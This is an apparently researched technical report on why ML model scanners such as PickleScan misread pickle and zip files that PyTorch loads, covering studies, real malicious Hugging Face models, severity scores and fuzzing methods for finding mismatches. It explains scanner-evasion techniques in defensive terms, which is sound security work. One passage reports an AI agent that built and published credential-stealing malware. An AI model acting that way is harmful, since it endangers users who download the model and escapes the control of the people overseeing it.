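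According to PyPI, ModelAudit's standalone pickle scanner detects whether a file is a plain pickle or a PyTorch zip archive, lists the pickles inside an archive, and merges the results into one report.

An operator can still bring back the original problem by using PickleScan's filters, which include or exclude files by name during a folder scan. An example in picklescan's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* scans only files ending in `.pkl` and skips a folder named `cache`. With those settings, PickleScan would never open a malicious `model.bin`, even though it can now recognise one.

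## How widespread is the problem, and has it been used in attacks?

In researchers' tests, scanners have failed on most known kinds of parser differential, but attackers seem to have made little use of these differentials. Most of the malicious models found on Hugging Face either contained an ordinary pickle, which scanners could read, or did not rely on pickle.

### Four scanners in 2025

In the broadest measurement, from August 2025, Liu and colleagues tested PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online scanner. They made malicious models for each of their 22 loading paths and nine scanner exceptions.

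The tests of the loading paths deliberately used an obvious payload, a direct call to `os.system`. Scanners look for that function by name, so any scanner that reached the pickle should have flagged it. A miss therefore meant that the scanner had not read the pickle, not that its blocklist had a gap.

All four scanners missed the same 19 of the 22 paths. The other three were a plain pickle, a pickle in a zip archive, and a pickle in a zip archive inside another zip archive. Protect AI's scanner did best, handling all three at least partly. Support for these three was still incomplete. For example, Hugging Face's scanner could read a zipped PyTorch checkpoint but not a zipped NumPy file. Seven of the nine exceptions got past every scanner.

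The figure of 19 out of 22 counts kinds of file, so it does not mean that scanners miss 86% of malicious models. An ordinary PyTorch checkpoint uses one of the three paths that scanners could handle. Twelve of the 19 misses overlap, because they involve the same six Joblib compression formats, either alone or inside a NeMo archive. The results also do not separate scan errors from clean verdicts, so they cannot show how many files would have got past a system that blocks any file whose scan fails.

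The same study suggests that an attacker might not need to disguise the file format. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions in Python's standard library, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas that could help an attack. They put these functions in plain pickles, which all four scanners could read. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

### Smaller retests in 2026

In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues published a retest of samples from earlier research. Three used unusual loading paths, one triggered a scanner exception, and five were stacked pickles, in which the payload comes after the first pickle in the file. The table shows how many samples each defence flagged or refused to load.

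| Defence | Loading paths (3) | Exception (1) | Stacked pickles (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan 0.0.32 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Weights-only loading, PyTorch 2.9.1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | 3 | 1 | 5 |

ModelTracer loads the model and records the requests the model makes to the operating system. Like weights-only loading, it uses the real loader to open the file, which avoids most parser differentials. Fickling's perfect result is less informative because Fickling also flags most harmless models.

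These samples are far too few to support a detection rate. The study cites a single test repository for the stacked pickles, so the five files are probably variations on one attack. The result for the exception is even weaker, because an asterisk marks a crash or failed scan for that sample without showing which scanner it applies to.

The table also doesn't show why ModelScan missed the stacked pickles. ModelScan may have stopped after the first pickle, or it may have read the later ones and found nothing on its blocklist. The second explanation is plausible because the attack used `zlib`, which may not be on the blocklist. If that explanation is right, ModelScan's misses would not be parser differentials.

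The Fickling result conflicts with the newer test by Qin and colleagues, in which Fickling could not scan any of the seven loading-path samples. The two tests probably used different samples, but Pradhan and colleagues do not specify their three paths. Their earlier test does not show that Fickling can open nested or compressed files in general.

Qin and colleagues also measured a silent miss, which most of the other tests do not isolate. A pickle can request an import by number, which Python looks up in a registry to find the name. In two test files, the pickle changed the registry first, so the number led to a dangerous function. ModelScan completed both scans and found nothing wrong. PickleScan flagged the files because it did not recognise the import used to change the registry, and Fickling failed to scan them because of a bug. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tracks changes to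 the registry and detected both attacks.

Pradhan and colleagues' headline result, that one of their new attacks evaded 63% of scanner tests, is not evidence about parser differentials, because none of their three attacks uses one. In the attack that produced this result, the victim installs a package that replaces a trusted Python class, such as `OrderedDict`, with a version that runs code. The scanner and the loader both read the name `OrderedDict` correctly, but the code behind the name has changed on the victim's computer. The other two attacks import extra modules, which the victim has to install or download with the model.

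### Malicious models in use

The best evidence on what attackers do comes from malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face. Pradhan and colleagues ran the same five defences on 85 such models from MalHug, a collection published in 2024. PickleScan and ModelScan each flagged 84 of them. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the high detection rate to the models' use of Python's built-in `exec`, which most scanners block. Evidently, nearly all of these attackers either didn't try to evade the scanners or tried and failed.

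MalHug is older than most of the flaws described here, so later attackers could have learned from the published research, but the reports from 2025 and 2026 contain little sign that they did.

The nullifAI models, from January 2025, come closest to an attack using a parser differential, because their broken pickle files could stop PickleScan. But a victim would have had to unpack the files before loading them, and nobody has established who uploaded the models or whether they harmed anyone.

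Three reports from late 2026 describe malicious models that did not rely on parser differentials. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. The attacker exploited trust in a well-known name.

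A second case involved a model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. An AI agent published the model on 24 November. The malicious code was in accompanying Python files, which ran if a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code`, a setting that lets code from the model's repository run. The agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its own keys. Hugging Face showed no warning for a second model from the same account. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

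The third report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), describes a much larger search. A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models locally that does not use pickle. Two of the files had a Windows remote access program after the end of the model data, where the loader never reads. The attacker later changed the models' chat templates, which arrange a conversation into the text a model receives. The new templates made the models output instructions for users to run a command that would extract and start the hidden program.

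This attack can work even when the scanner and loader read the file the same way. The loader ignores the extra bytes, so a scanner that also ignored them would satisfy the definition L(*f*) ⊆ S(*f*) and still miss the malware. The danger comes from a person running the command. This is a good reason for a scanner to examine the whole file, including the parts that no loader would use.

The "2400+ victims" in the title are downloads. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face does not count people, so the number of users could be lower. A download also does not show that anyone ran the command.

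By contrast, the published attacks on PickleScan's zip and file name checks are demonstrations by the researchers who found the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* calls the three flaws JFrog reported "zero-day", a term that often suggests attackers are already using a flaw that has no fix. The article reports no such attacks, and PickleScan had fixed all three three months before JFrog's December advisory.

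Official records also point to demonstrations. In GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "poc", short for proof of concept. CISA gave the file name flaw the same label. It made both assessments on 17 September 2025, the day the records appeared, so they are little evidence of later use. GCVE also shows a forecast from October 2026, known as an EPSS score, that puts the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days at about 1.5%.

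### Could attacks have gone unnoticed?

Researchers usually use scanners to find malicious models, so their counts would miss a file that every scanner misread. A victim might not notice the attack either, since the model can still work after the payload runs.

As a partial check, Qin and colleagues surveyed popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files, and Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them, about 7%. One of the 685 was in an IBM Granite repository with 2.6 million monthly downloads.

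The researchers inspected all 685 by hand with Python's `pickletools` and found nothing malicious. They also inspected the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them harmless.

Few of the missing results seem to come from files that PickleScan cannot read. When Qin and colleagues ran the latest version, it successfully scanned all but about 11 of the 685 files (98.4%). Hugging Face may have been using an older version, or some of the files may never have reached its scanner. ModelScan successfully scanned only 69.5% of the files. Scans therefore fail often enough on harmless models that one failure is weak evidence of an attack.

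The survey cannot rule out attacks on less popular models. An attacker can target one company by sending it a link to a new repository, which does not need 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face may also have removed some malicious models before the researchers collected their sample. But the survey makes it less likely that popular models contain many malicious payloads that scanners have failed to read.

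### Severity scores from 5.3 to 9.8

The public severity scores are a confusing guide to the danger. They come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attack requires a user to do something and how much it harms a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The table compares the scores for three of the PickleScan flaws from earlier sections.

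| Flaw | CVSS version | Score | Needs a user's help? | Assumed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different names | 4.0 | 5.3 | Yes | None to confidentiality, low to the rest |
| Different names | 3.1 | 6.5 | No | None to confidentiality, low to the rest |
| Wrong CRC | 4.0 | 9.3 | No | High |
| Wrong CRC | 3.1 | 9.8 | No | High |
| Misleading extension | 4.0 | 9.3 | No | High |
| Misleading extension | 3.1 | 7.8 | Yes | High |

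Sonatype found the first flaw and JFrog found the other two. Each company also assigned the CVE numbers and version 4.0 scores for the flaws it found. NVD's *CVE-2025-1944 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2025-10155 Detail* (2025) show that the two companies answered the scoring questions very differently, although the flaws have much the same effect.

Sonatype scored only the failed scan and gave it 5.3, while JFrog also counted the damage if someone then loads the file and gave it 9.3. Both companies used the same version of CVSS, so the difference comes entirely from what they counted.

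The scoring version matters much less. For the CRC flaw, JFrog and the US National Vulnerability Database gave equivalent answers in versions 4.0 and 3.1, and the scores differ by only half a point. The file name flaw's score drops further, from 9.3 to 7.8, because the answers also changed. The version 3.1 score in OSV's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) is based on an attack that happens on the victim's own computer and needs the user's help. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the two scores together without explaining the difference.

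JFrog's answer on user interaction is hard to defend when a person downloads a model and decides to load it. It makes more sense for an automated system that scans and loads models without anyone's involvement, provided the system still loads a model when the scanner hits an error. CISA rated the CRC flaw's technical impact "partial" rather than "total", which falls between the two companies' estimates of harm. A company that patches only flaws with scores above 7 would fix JFrog's and ignore Sonatype's, though there is no good technical reason to treat them differently.

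### Discoverers who sell scanners

Several companies that publish these flaws sell security products. JFrog has its own model scanner, ReversingLabs sells Spectra Assure, and Sonatype sells software supply chain security. PickleScan is free, so a report of its failures can help sell a commercial alternative. One lesson in Infosecurity Magazine's account of JFrog's findings is the danger of relying on a single scanning tool. That advice suits a company selling another scanner, but it is also sensible, since Hugging Face's commercial scanners caught a disguised pickle that PickleScan had dismissed as "not a pickle".

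Academic researchers also have a stake in their results. Protect AI paid Liu and colleagues $6,000 through its bug bounty programme, and its scanner performed best in their tests. The payment gives little reason to suspect bias, because it rewarded them for finding flaws, including some in Protect AI's scanner. Qin and colleagues' own tool, DITTO, came first in a benchmark they assembled, which included attacks they had designed it to catch.

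These interests are more likely to affect the choice of target, the severity score and the claims about rival products than the finding that a flaw exists. Anyone can check the flaws in PickleScan, because its code and PyTorch's are public and old versions remain available. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) names the function at fault and the version with the fix. Maitre's decision to fix the flaws further confirms them. The Jina AI model that PickleScan could not scan is a harmless public test file for the CRC flaw.

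Results from online scanners are much harder to check. Protect AI has upgraded its service since Liu and colleagues tested it, so nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. ReversingLabs says Spectra Assure detected the nullifAI models, but this is also hard to verify because the product is commercial and Hugging Face has deleted the models.

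## Why do these mismatches keep recurring?

Most of these mismatches arose because someone wrote a second program to read a format, and it treated unusual files differently from the loader. This is likely when the format is vague, the two readers were built for different jobs, loaders still accept old formats, or one scanner has to match many loaders. Antivirus scanners and Android phones had the same problem more than ten years ago.

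### Vague formats

A format's specification describes correct files but often doesn't define how a program should handle a faulty one. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, give the example of an archive with a damaged entry. Some programs extract only the intact entries, some stop with an error, and others try to repair the damage or ignore the bad checksum.

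This explains the zip flaws well. When an entry has two different names or a wrong CRC, it is reasonable for Python's `zipfile` to refuse it and for PyTorch to accept it.

Pickle is even more loosely defined, since the closest thing to a specification is the commentary in Python's source code. Even Python's own tools parse some pickles differently. In an example from *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a malicious pickle contains an integer in non-decimal notation. Python's two unpicklers, one written in Python and one in C, both accepted the number and ran the payload, but PickleScan stopped with a parsing error and reported zero scanned files. The error probably came from `genops`, which is also part of Python.

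Some flaws were mistakes by the scanners' developers that a better specification would not have prevented. PickleScan's search for STACK_GLOBAL names skipped the first instruction, and Fickling lost calls made by OBJ, although Python's behaviour was clear in both cases.

### Readers built for different jobs

People complain when a loader refuses a file that other programs can open, so its developers have a reason to relax its checks. PyTorch's developers turned off the CRC check after such a case. PickleScan uses `zipfile`, which has strict checks, although scanner users would rather see the contents of a damaged file than have it rejected.

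This accounts for the name, flag and CRC flaws, but the loader isn't always the more tolerant program. PyTorch rejects some archives that `zipfile` opens. Many antivirus scanners ignore checksums because they look for malware, not damage. Jana and Shmatikov found that this let some attacks through, even though a scanner that ignores checksums should accept more files. PickleScan's decision to ignore CRCs is sounder because PyTorch ignores them too.

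A mismatch also does more harm if it makes the scanner stop scanning, as it did with PickleScan in Sonatype's flag test. PickleScan's developers could change this behavior without making its parsing match PyTorch's any more closely.

### Old formats and new releases

Loaders have to open files that people saved years ago, so they still handle PyTorch's tar format, its magic number and its series of pickles, as well as the OBJ opcode. A developer who tests a scanner only on current checkpoints will rarely come across them.

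Loaders can also drop features. Jana and Shmatikov note that GNU tar, a standard Linux archive program, supported one kind of header record up to version 1.16 and later stopped. A scanner that protects users of both older and newer versions has to account for both ways of reading a file that contains this record.

For many model formats, the loader's code is the only complete description. PyTorch's documentation lists the entries in a checkpoint, but a developer has to read the code to learn that PyTorch ignores CRCs. The magic-number flaw is a similar case, which GitLab's *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* (2026) attributes to an "implementation difference" between PickleScan and PyTorch.

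Model scanner developers can at least read PyTorch's code, whereas antivirus developers often had to work out closed formats by slow trial and error. Jana and Shmatikov cite a list of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 of them from file processing.

Changes in new releases explain few of the known PickleScan flaws. The CRC difference, for example, dates from about 2020. The clearest case of a new release causing a mismatch is Keras 3.11.0, which added a route to `torch.load` that scanner developers had no reason to expect.

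### One scanner, many loaders

An attacker needs only one file that the scanner misreads and some loader accepts. If users might open a file *f* with any of *n* loaders, the condition for a complete scan becomes:

L₁(*f*) ∪ L₂(*f*) ∪ … ∪ Lₙ(*f*) ⊆ S(*f*)

A scanner has to read every possible file the way each loader does, including each loader version that reads files differently. Jana and Shmatikov describe a similar requirement for antivirus scanners. The scanner must produce the result that the specification prescribes for a correct file, but for a faulty one it must produce every result that any of the users' programs would, including those caused by bugs.

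A developer who is careful about every detail could still leave a mismatch between the scanner and the loader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a loader handles 100 unusual features in its own way, and that the scanner's developer has a 99% chance of matching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of matching all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The attacker can also look for the gap in private, because PickleScan is free to download. Keeping the choice of scanner secret would not help much, since Jana and Shmatikov got three of their attacks past Gmail's scanner without knowing which product Google used. They also note that an attacker can combine tricks in one file to evade several scanners.

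Scanners that share code can also share mistakes, such as the STACK_GLOBAL error, which makes attacks even easier. Pradhan and colleagues describe PickleScan and ModelScan as variants of scanners that Hugging Face uses, so a second scan with one of these tools may repeat the first scan's error.

### Antivirus scanners in 2012

Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 antivirus scanners with five simple viruses, altering only the metadata of each infected file. They counted an attack as successful if the scanner detected the virus in the original file but not in the altered one, and at least one ordinary program could still open the altered file.

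They found 45 attacks of two kinds. "Chameleon" attacks misled the scanner about the file's type, as a misleading extension did with PickleScan. "Werewolf" attacks made the scanner misread the file's structure, as the damaged zip archives did. All 36 scanners were vulnerable to both kinds, and one attack worked on 35 of them, according to the paper's table of results.

The study also shows how hard it is to predict what a user's program will do, since even two programs with the same parser can give users different results. The researchers made a tar archive whose header overstated the length of its only file. 7-Zip could not extract the file, but GNU tar extracted it with a warning. File Roller, a graphical program that runs GNU tar in the background, reported a failure because GNU tar had returned an error code.

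### Android's master key bugs

An Android app is a zip archive, called an APK, that its developer digitally signs. In 2013, Android used one zip reader, written in Java, to check the signature and another, written in C, to load the app's code. In *Exploit (& Fix) Android "Master Key"*, saurik (2013) traced a serious flaw to the difference between the two readers.

A zip archive can contain two entries with the same name. Cisco Talos, a security research group, explains that Android's verifier checked only the last one, while the loader used the first. An attacker could therefore add new code to an app without invalidating its signature. NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail* lists Android 1.6 to 4.2 as affected.

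Fixing the treatment of duplicate names left two more signature bugs in the same pair of readers, which became public that year. Both involved length fields that determine where an entry's data begins. In *Yet Another Android Master Key Bug*, saurik (2013) found a warning in the Java code's comments that one of these lengths could differ between the local header and the central directory. The code below the comment handled that length correctly but read a second length from the central directory, while the C++ reader read that second length from the local header.

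Android's developers eventually went beyond individual patches. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* reports that the remedy came to include using the same parser for both jobs. The Android Open Source Project acknowledges that the original signatures left zip metadata unprotected. Android 7.0 introduced a new kind of signature that, according to the project's *APK signature scheme v2*, covers the whole file and detects any change to the protected parts.

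This is a close precedent for PickleScan's zip flaws. However, Android's developers controlled both the verifier and the loader, so they could replace either one, while PickleScan's developer does not control PyTorch.

### The retracted Zombie ZIP warning

A more recent case looks similar but is much weaker evidence. On 9 March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, which is sponsored by the US government, warned about malformed zip archives. The technique, called Zombie ZIP (CVE-2026-0866), changes the header field that names an entry's compression method. An antivirus scanner that relies on this field tries the wrong method and cannot examine the contents.

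In its original warning, the centre assumed that ordinary programs could still extract the file, but further tests showed that they could not. Standard tools, including 7-Zip and Python's `zipfile`, rely on the same field and also fail, so an attacker would need a special program on the victim's computer to recover the payload. The centre retracted its warning on 24 March. The revised text, *Vulnerability Note VU#976247* (2026), describes the technique as a way of disguising a file and no longer classifies it as a vulnerability.

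The note lists 29 vendors, and only Cisco had sent a statement. Cisco confirmed that its ClamAV scanner could not read such files and said it would consider an improvement.

The retraction fits the definition of a parser differential used here. If none of the victim's usual programs can open an archive, L(*f*) is empty for all of them, and the scanner has missed nothing that they would run. The PyTorch cases are different because the victim already has the tolerant zip reader, which comes with PyTorch.

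### Formats simple enough to compare

Some researchers blame the formats. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language with a precise grammar. A program should check the whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it, and the grammar should be simple enough for developers to show that two parsers agree.

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, base the argument on a mathematical limit. Let A(G) be the set of all inputs that a grammar G accepts. Two parsers with grammars G and H accept the same files if:

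A(G) = A(H)

An algorithm can always decide whether two grammars define the same set of valid inputs if both are deterministic context-free grammars, which can describe nested data as long as the parser never has to guess between two readings. No algorithm can decide this in every case for context-free grammars in general, or for anything more complex.

Many file formats exceed this limit because they contain length fields. A length changes how a parser must read the bytes that follow, which makes the grammar at least context-sensitive. Zip archives contain lengths and positions, and many pickle opcodes include the length of the text that follows. No general tool could therefore determine, for every pair of parsers for formats this complex, whether both accept the same files.

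Checking that a scanner accepts everything the loader accepts, without requiring an exact match, is even harder. According to Sassaman and colleagues, no algorithm can decide this in every case, even for deterministic context-free grammars. Developers who want such a guarantee would do better to make the two parsers match exactly.

Parsers that accept the same file can still interpret it differently. Both Android readers, for example, accepted an archive with duplicate names but chose different entries.

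The mathematics is a weak explanation for the PickleScan flaws. A limit on all possible parsers does not stop a developer from comparing two particular ones, and most of these flaws are visible in a few lines of code. The practical advice from Momot and colleagues explains more. They warn against programs that mix checking with processing, because part of a bad input takes effect before the program finds the fault. Python's unpickler works this way by design, which is why a broken pickle can still run its payload.

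Momot and colleagues also reviewed 47 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimated that better-designed input handling would have prevented 35 of them (74.5%). The figure depends on their judgement of each flaw, but it supports their claim that input handling causes many bugs even in well-studied software. They think it is impossible to find and fix all such bugs one at a time.

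### Could patches use up the supply?

There is a good case for the opposing view, that these are ordinary bugs and developers will eventually fix them all. The fix for the STACK_GLOBAL flaw, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* reproduces, changed the end point of one loop. The zip format has a limited number of fields, and PyTorch's checkpoint format changes slowly. Most of PickleScan's known mismatches had also existed for years before anyone reported them, so they look more like a backlog of old mistakes than a steady supply of new ones.

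PickleScan's releases seem to show that backlog shrinking. The dates for 2025 are from Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities*, a list of the program's versions:

| Version | Release date | What PickleScan could newly handle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.19 | 29 January 2025 | Threats in broken pickles (probably this version) |
| 0.0.22 | 6 March 2025 | Pickles with unusual extensions inside a checkpoint |
| 0.0.23 | 9 March 2025 | Zip entries with differing names or altered flags |
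| 0.0.27 | 10 August 2025 | An import whose name is in the first instruction |
| 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 | Wrong CRCs, and plain pickles with PyTorch extensions |
| 1.0.3 | 16 February 2026 | Magic numbers that a function call produces |

Seven of the eight fixes came in 2025 and the other in 2026. In November 2026, vuln.today's *Picklescan*, a collection of the program's CVE entries, listed 56 flaws, none affecting version 1.0.4 or later.

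Fifty of the 56 PickleScan CVE entries on vuln.today appeared in June and July 2026. Most describe flaws that PickleScan had fixed in 2025, so the dates don't show a sudden rise in new flaws. Only five of the 56 entries concern how PickleScan reads a file. Nearly all the others concern dangerous functions missing from its blocklist. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* lists 58 entries. The extra two are probably Sonatype's name and flag flaws, which vuln.today leaves out. Including them would bring the file-reading flaws to seven of 58, or 12%.

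A lack of new CVEs is also poor evidence that no mismatches remain. When Snyk compiled its list, version 1.0.0 was the latest release and had no known flaws. vuln.today now lists six flaws that affect it, including the magic-number flaw, which Liu and colleagues had described about five months before that release.

Some published mismatches are missing from vuln.today's list, including the tar and compressed Joblib files that Qin and colleagues found the latest PickleScan could not scan, and the unusual number described in *PickleFuzzer*. PickleScan's developers have fixed many individual mismatches, but not yet all the ones that researchers have published.

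One way to estimate how many remain would be to have two teams search the same versions of a scanner and a loader independently. If the teams find *a* and *b* mismatches, with *m* in common, the total is roughly:

N ≈ *ab* / *m*

Suppose two teams each find 20 mismatches. If 15 are the same, the estimated total is about 27, and patches could soon fix nearly all of them. If only two are the same, the estimate is about 200. The true number is probably higher than the estimate because both teams will tend to find the easy cases first. The existing studies can't be used for this calculation because they used different versions and methods.

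It would also help to know when each newly found mismatch was introduced. If researchers keep finding them in old code, and find fewer each year, the backlog is probably running out. If most come from recent loader releases, as the Keras one did, patching will never eliminate them. A company that uses one loader and rarely updates it could still fix all the mismatches that affect it, but a public site would need new patches for as long as loaders kept changing.

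## How can mismatches be found by testing?

Differential testing lets a developer look for mismatches without knowing in advance what they are. A program gives the same file to two parsers and records any difference in how they handle it. The developer doesn't need to know which parser is right, so the method suits pickle, which has no official specification.

The test files usually come from a fuzzer, a program that generates them in large numbers. An ordinary fuzzer runs one program and checks for crashes. Kallus, Smith and Utley (2023) note in *dippy gram* that this works badly for bugs that don't cause crashes or memory errors. For example, a scanner can open the wrong entry in an archive and report it as clean without crashing. A differential fuzzer would detect the mismatch if the loader opened a different entry.

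### ZipDiff and 50 zip parsers

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this kind on zip archives. Its fuzzer, ZipDiff, compared 50 zip parsers written in 19 programming languages.

ZipDiff makes its test archives by altering zip's own structures. In the main experiment, it processed archives in batches of 500. Each parser ran in a separate Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, and extracted every archive into its own folder. ZipDiff then compared the folders and kept the archives that the parsers had extracted differently. A session lasted 24 hours. The researchers recommend at least 128 GB of memory, partly because the extracted files can be very large.

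You and colleagues sorted the causes into 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them new, in three categories. They then built harmless sample archives for every variant of each type and ran all 50 parsers on them. They reported that 1,221 of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers disagreed on at least one type. Running the samples took about 40 minutes, so repeating this test takes much less time than repeating the fuzzing that led to the samples.

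A scanner that uses a different zip library from the loader's is therefore almost certain to parse some files differently. The figure doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are, since a pair of libraries that differs on one type of ambiguity counts the same as a pair that differs on all 14. But the researchers exploited some of them to get files past secure email gateways and to alter a signed Java archive without failing the signature check in Spring Boot, a Java framework. Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot issued CVEs for the flaws. The paper also proposes seven ways to reduce the ambiguities.

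The README for *ZipDiff* names three of the parsers: Info-ZIP, 7-Zip and Swift's ZIPFoundation. It doesn't mention Python's `zipfile` or PyTorch's reader, so the 1,221 pairs can't be treated as a measurement of those two. Developers can add parsers to ZipDiff. To add PyTorch's reader, they would need a small program that uses it to extract entries to a folder. The most important entry to compare would be `data.pkl`.

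### Python's three pickle parsers

*PickleFuzzer* describes a differential fuzzer that gives generated pickles to Python's two unpicklers and to `pickletools`. The fuzzer records a disagreement if one parser raises an exception and another doesn't, or if the two unpicklers finish with different objects in their stack or memo.

To load random pickles safely, the fuzzer replaces every import with a harmless stand-in, such as a function that does nothing. It chooses the stand-in based on the requested name, so both unpicklers always get the same one.

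In a week, the fuzzer produced more than 42 million pickles that caused an error in some parsers but not in others. It also found about 1,500 differences in stored objects. Excluding duplicates, these results represented 13 distinct disagreements, all found within six minutes. A shorter run with larger values found one more.

In four of the 14, `pickletools` stopped at input that at least one unpickler accepted. One of these was the integer in non-decimal notation that made PickleScan fail. Python's developers had fixed three of the four before the paper appeared in May 2026. A scanner normally uses the `pickletools` module of the Python version it runs on, so operators have to update Python as well as the scanner to get these fixes.

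With so many duplicates, a developer needs a way to sort them. *The HTTP Garden* (2024), which tests web servers, groups inputs by which programs disagree. For *n* programs and an input *f*, it fills in an *n* × *n* table:

M(*f*)ᵢⱼ = 1 if programs *i* and *j* disagree about *f*, and 0 if they agree

Inputs with the same table probably have the same cause. Two of the PickleScan flaws show how this would work for zip archives, using the relaxed reader from version 0.0.23:

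| Archive | PyTorch and `zipfile` | PyTorch and relaxed reader | `zipfile` and relaxed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different names for `data.pkl` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong CRC for `data.pkl` | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows differ, so the developer would investigate two flaws. The method can also merge separate flaws. An archive with an unexpected disk number would have the same row as the one with a wrong CRC, although a different check causes the mismatch. The developer should therefore examine several files from each group and repeat the test after every fix.

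### Cisco's pickle-fuzzer

*PickleFuzzer* tests Python's own parsers. A separate tool, pickle-fuzzer, makes test files for scanners. Cisco's *Breaking the Jar* explains that changing random bytes works badly because most of the resulting files aren't valid pickles, so a scanner rejects them before it reaches the code that tracks the memo or works out the names of imports.

Pickle-fuzzer keeps its pickles valid by simulating the stack and the memo as it writes. At each step it lists the opcodes possible in the current state, picks one at random, sometimes changes its argument, and updates the simulated state. When the stack is empty, for example, it can add a number, but it can't use the opcode that makes a pair until it has added two values, such as 1 and 2.

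According to Cisco's *Pickle Fuzzer*, the tool covers versions 0 to 5 of the pickle format and by default writes 60 to 300 opcodes per file. It makes about 10,000 pickles a second on one processor core. A developer can repeat a run by reusing its seed, the number that determines the random choices, and can set the tool to run automatically on every proposed change to a scanner's code.

Cisco first ran it on the scanner in its own product, AI Defense, and then on ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan. Two mistakes kept turning up:

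- The scanner fetched an object from the memo without checking that the memo contained it.
- The scanner tried to add a byte array, a block of bytes that a program can modify, to a Python set. Sets don't accept byte arrays, so Python raised an exception.

Either mistake could crash a scanner or end its analysis early. Fickling 0.1.5 and PickleScan 0.0.32 contain fixes, but Cisco lists no fixed version of ModelScan. When Cisco uploaded a sample of each kind to Hugging Face, some of the site's scanners showed "Queued" indefinitely. ClamAV, which Cisco develops, flagged both files as suspicious.

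These were crashes, which are the easiest faults to notice. Pickle-fuzzer makes files but doesn't compare a scanner's results with a loader's. If a scanner finished normally but reported the wrong name for an import, a developer watching only for crashes would miss the mistake. To find such mistakes, the developer also has to unpickle each file, with stand-ins for the imports, and compare the names the loader looks up with those the scanner reports.

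### Starting from the scanner's exceptions

A fuzzer may take a long time to trigger a rare condition, such as one particular value in one field, but the code that checks for the condition is often easy to find because it raises an exception. Liu and colleagues found their nine scanner exceptions by looking for such code. A maintainer can do the same by listing the exceptions in the scanner and its libraries, making a harmless file to trigger each one, and opening each file with the real loader. The list has to include the libraries' exceptions because most of the nine were in Python's `zipfile`. If the loader unpickles the file, the scanner has a mismatch to fix. If the loader rejects the file without unpickling anything, the maintainer can cross that exception off the list.

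Checking each file with the loader saves maintainers a lot of work. Many exceptions don't need fixing because they are reasonable responses to files that no loader would open. The Zombie ZIP warning, since retracted, is an example of publishing before checking whether ordinary programs can open the file.

This search finds scan errors but is unlikely to find silent misses. Fickling raised no exception when it lost the calls made by OBJ, and neither did PickleScan when it skipped `config.p` because of its extension. A maintainer can catch some of these misses by also listing the places where the scanner skips an entry or returns early with no findings, and making a test file for each.

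### A regression test for scanners

A regression test runs after every change to a program to check that old faults haven't returned. A scanner's regression test needs a collection of unusual but harmless files that a loader will open. Each published flaw can supply one such file, and fuzzing and the exception search will supply more. Some can be real models, such as the Jina AI model with the bad CRC, a checkpoint from an old version of PyTorch, or a compressed Joblib file.

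Every pickle in the files the maintainer makes should import a unique made-up name, such as `marker.file17`. If the loader tries to import that name but the scanner doesn't list it, the scanner has missed the pickle or misread the name.

The test uses the actual loader as its reference and runs it in a container with no network access and limited memory. It intercepts the loader's unpickler, records each import the unpickler requests, and returns a harmless stand-in, as *PickleFuzzer* does. Weights-only mode should be off, because it would reject the first marker and the test would not show what else the loader might read.

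Let I_L(*f*) be the imports that the loader requests from a file *f*, and I_S(*f*) the imports that the scanner lists. The scanner passes if:

I_L(*f*) ⊆ I_S(*f*)

This is the condition for a complete scan from the first section, reduced to something that a short script can check. The possible results for a file with one marker are:

| Loader | Scanner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the marker | Lists the marker | Pass |
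| Requests the marker | Finishes without listing it | Fail, silent miss |
| Requests the marker | Stops with an error and doesn't list it | Fail, scan error |
| Refuses the file before requesting the marker | Any result | The file tests nothing with this loader |

The test should record the two kinds of failure separately and check the scanner's exit code. A file in the last row may still be useful for an older version of the loader.

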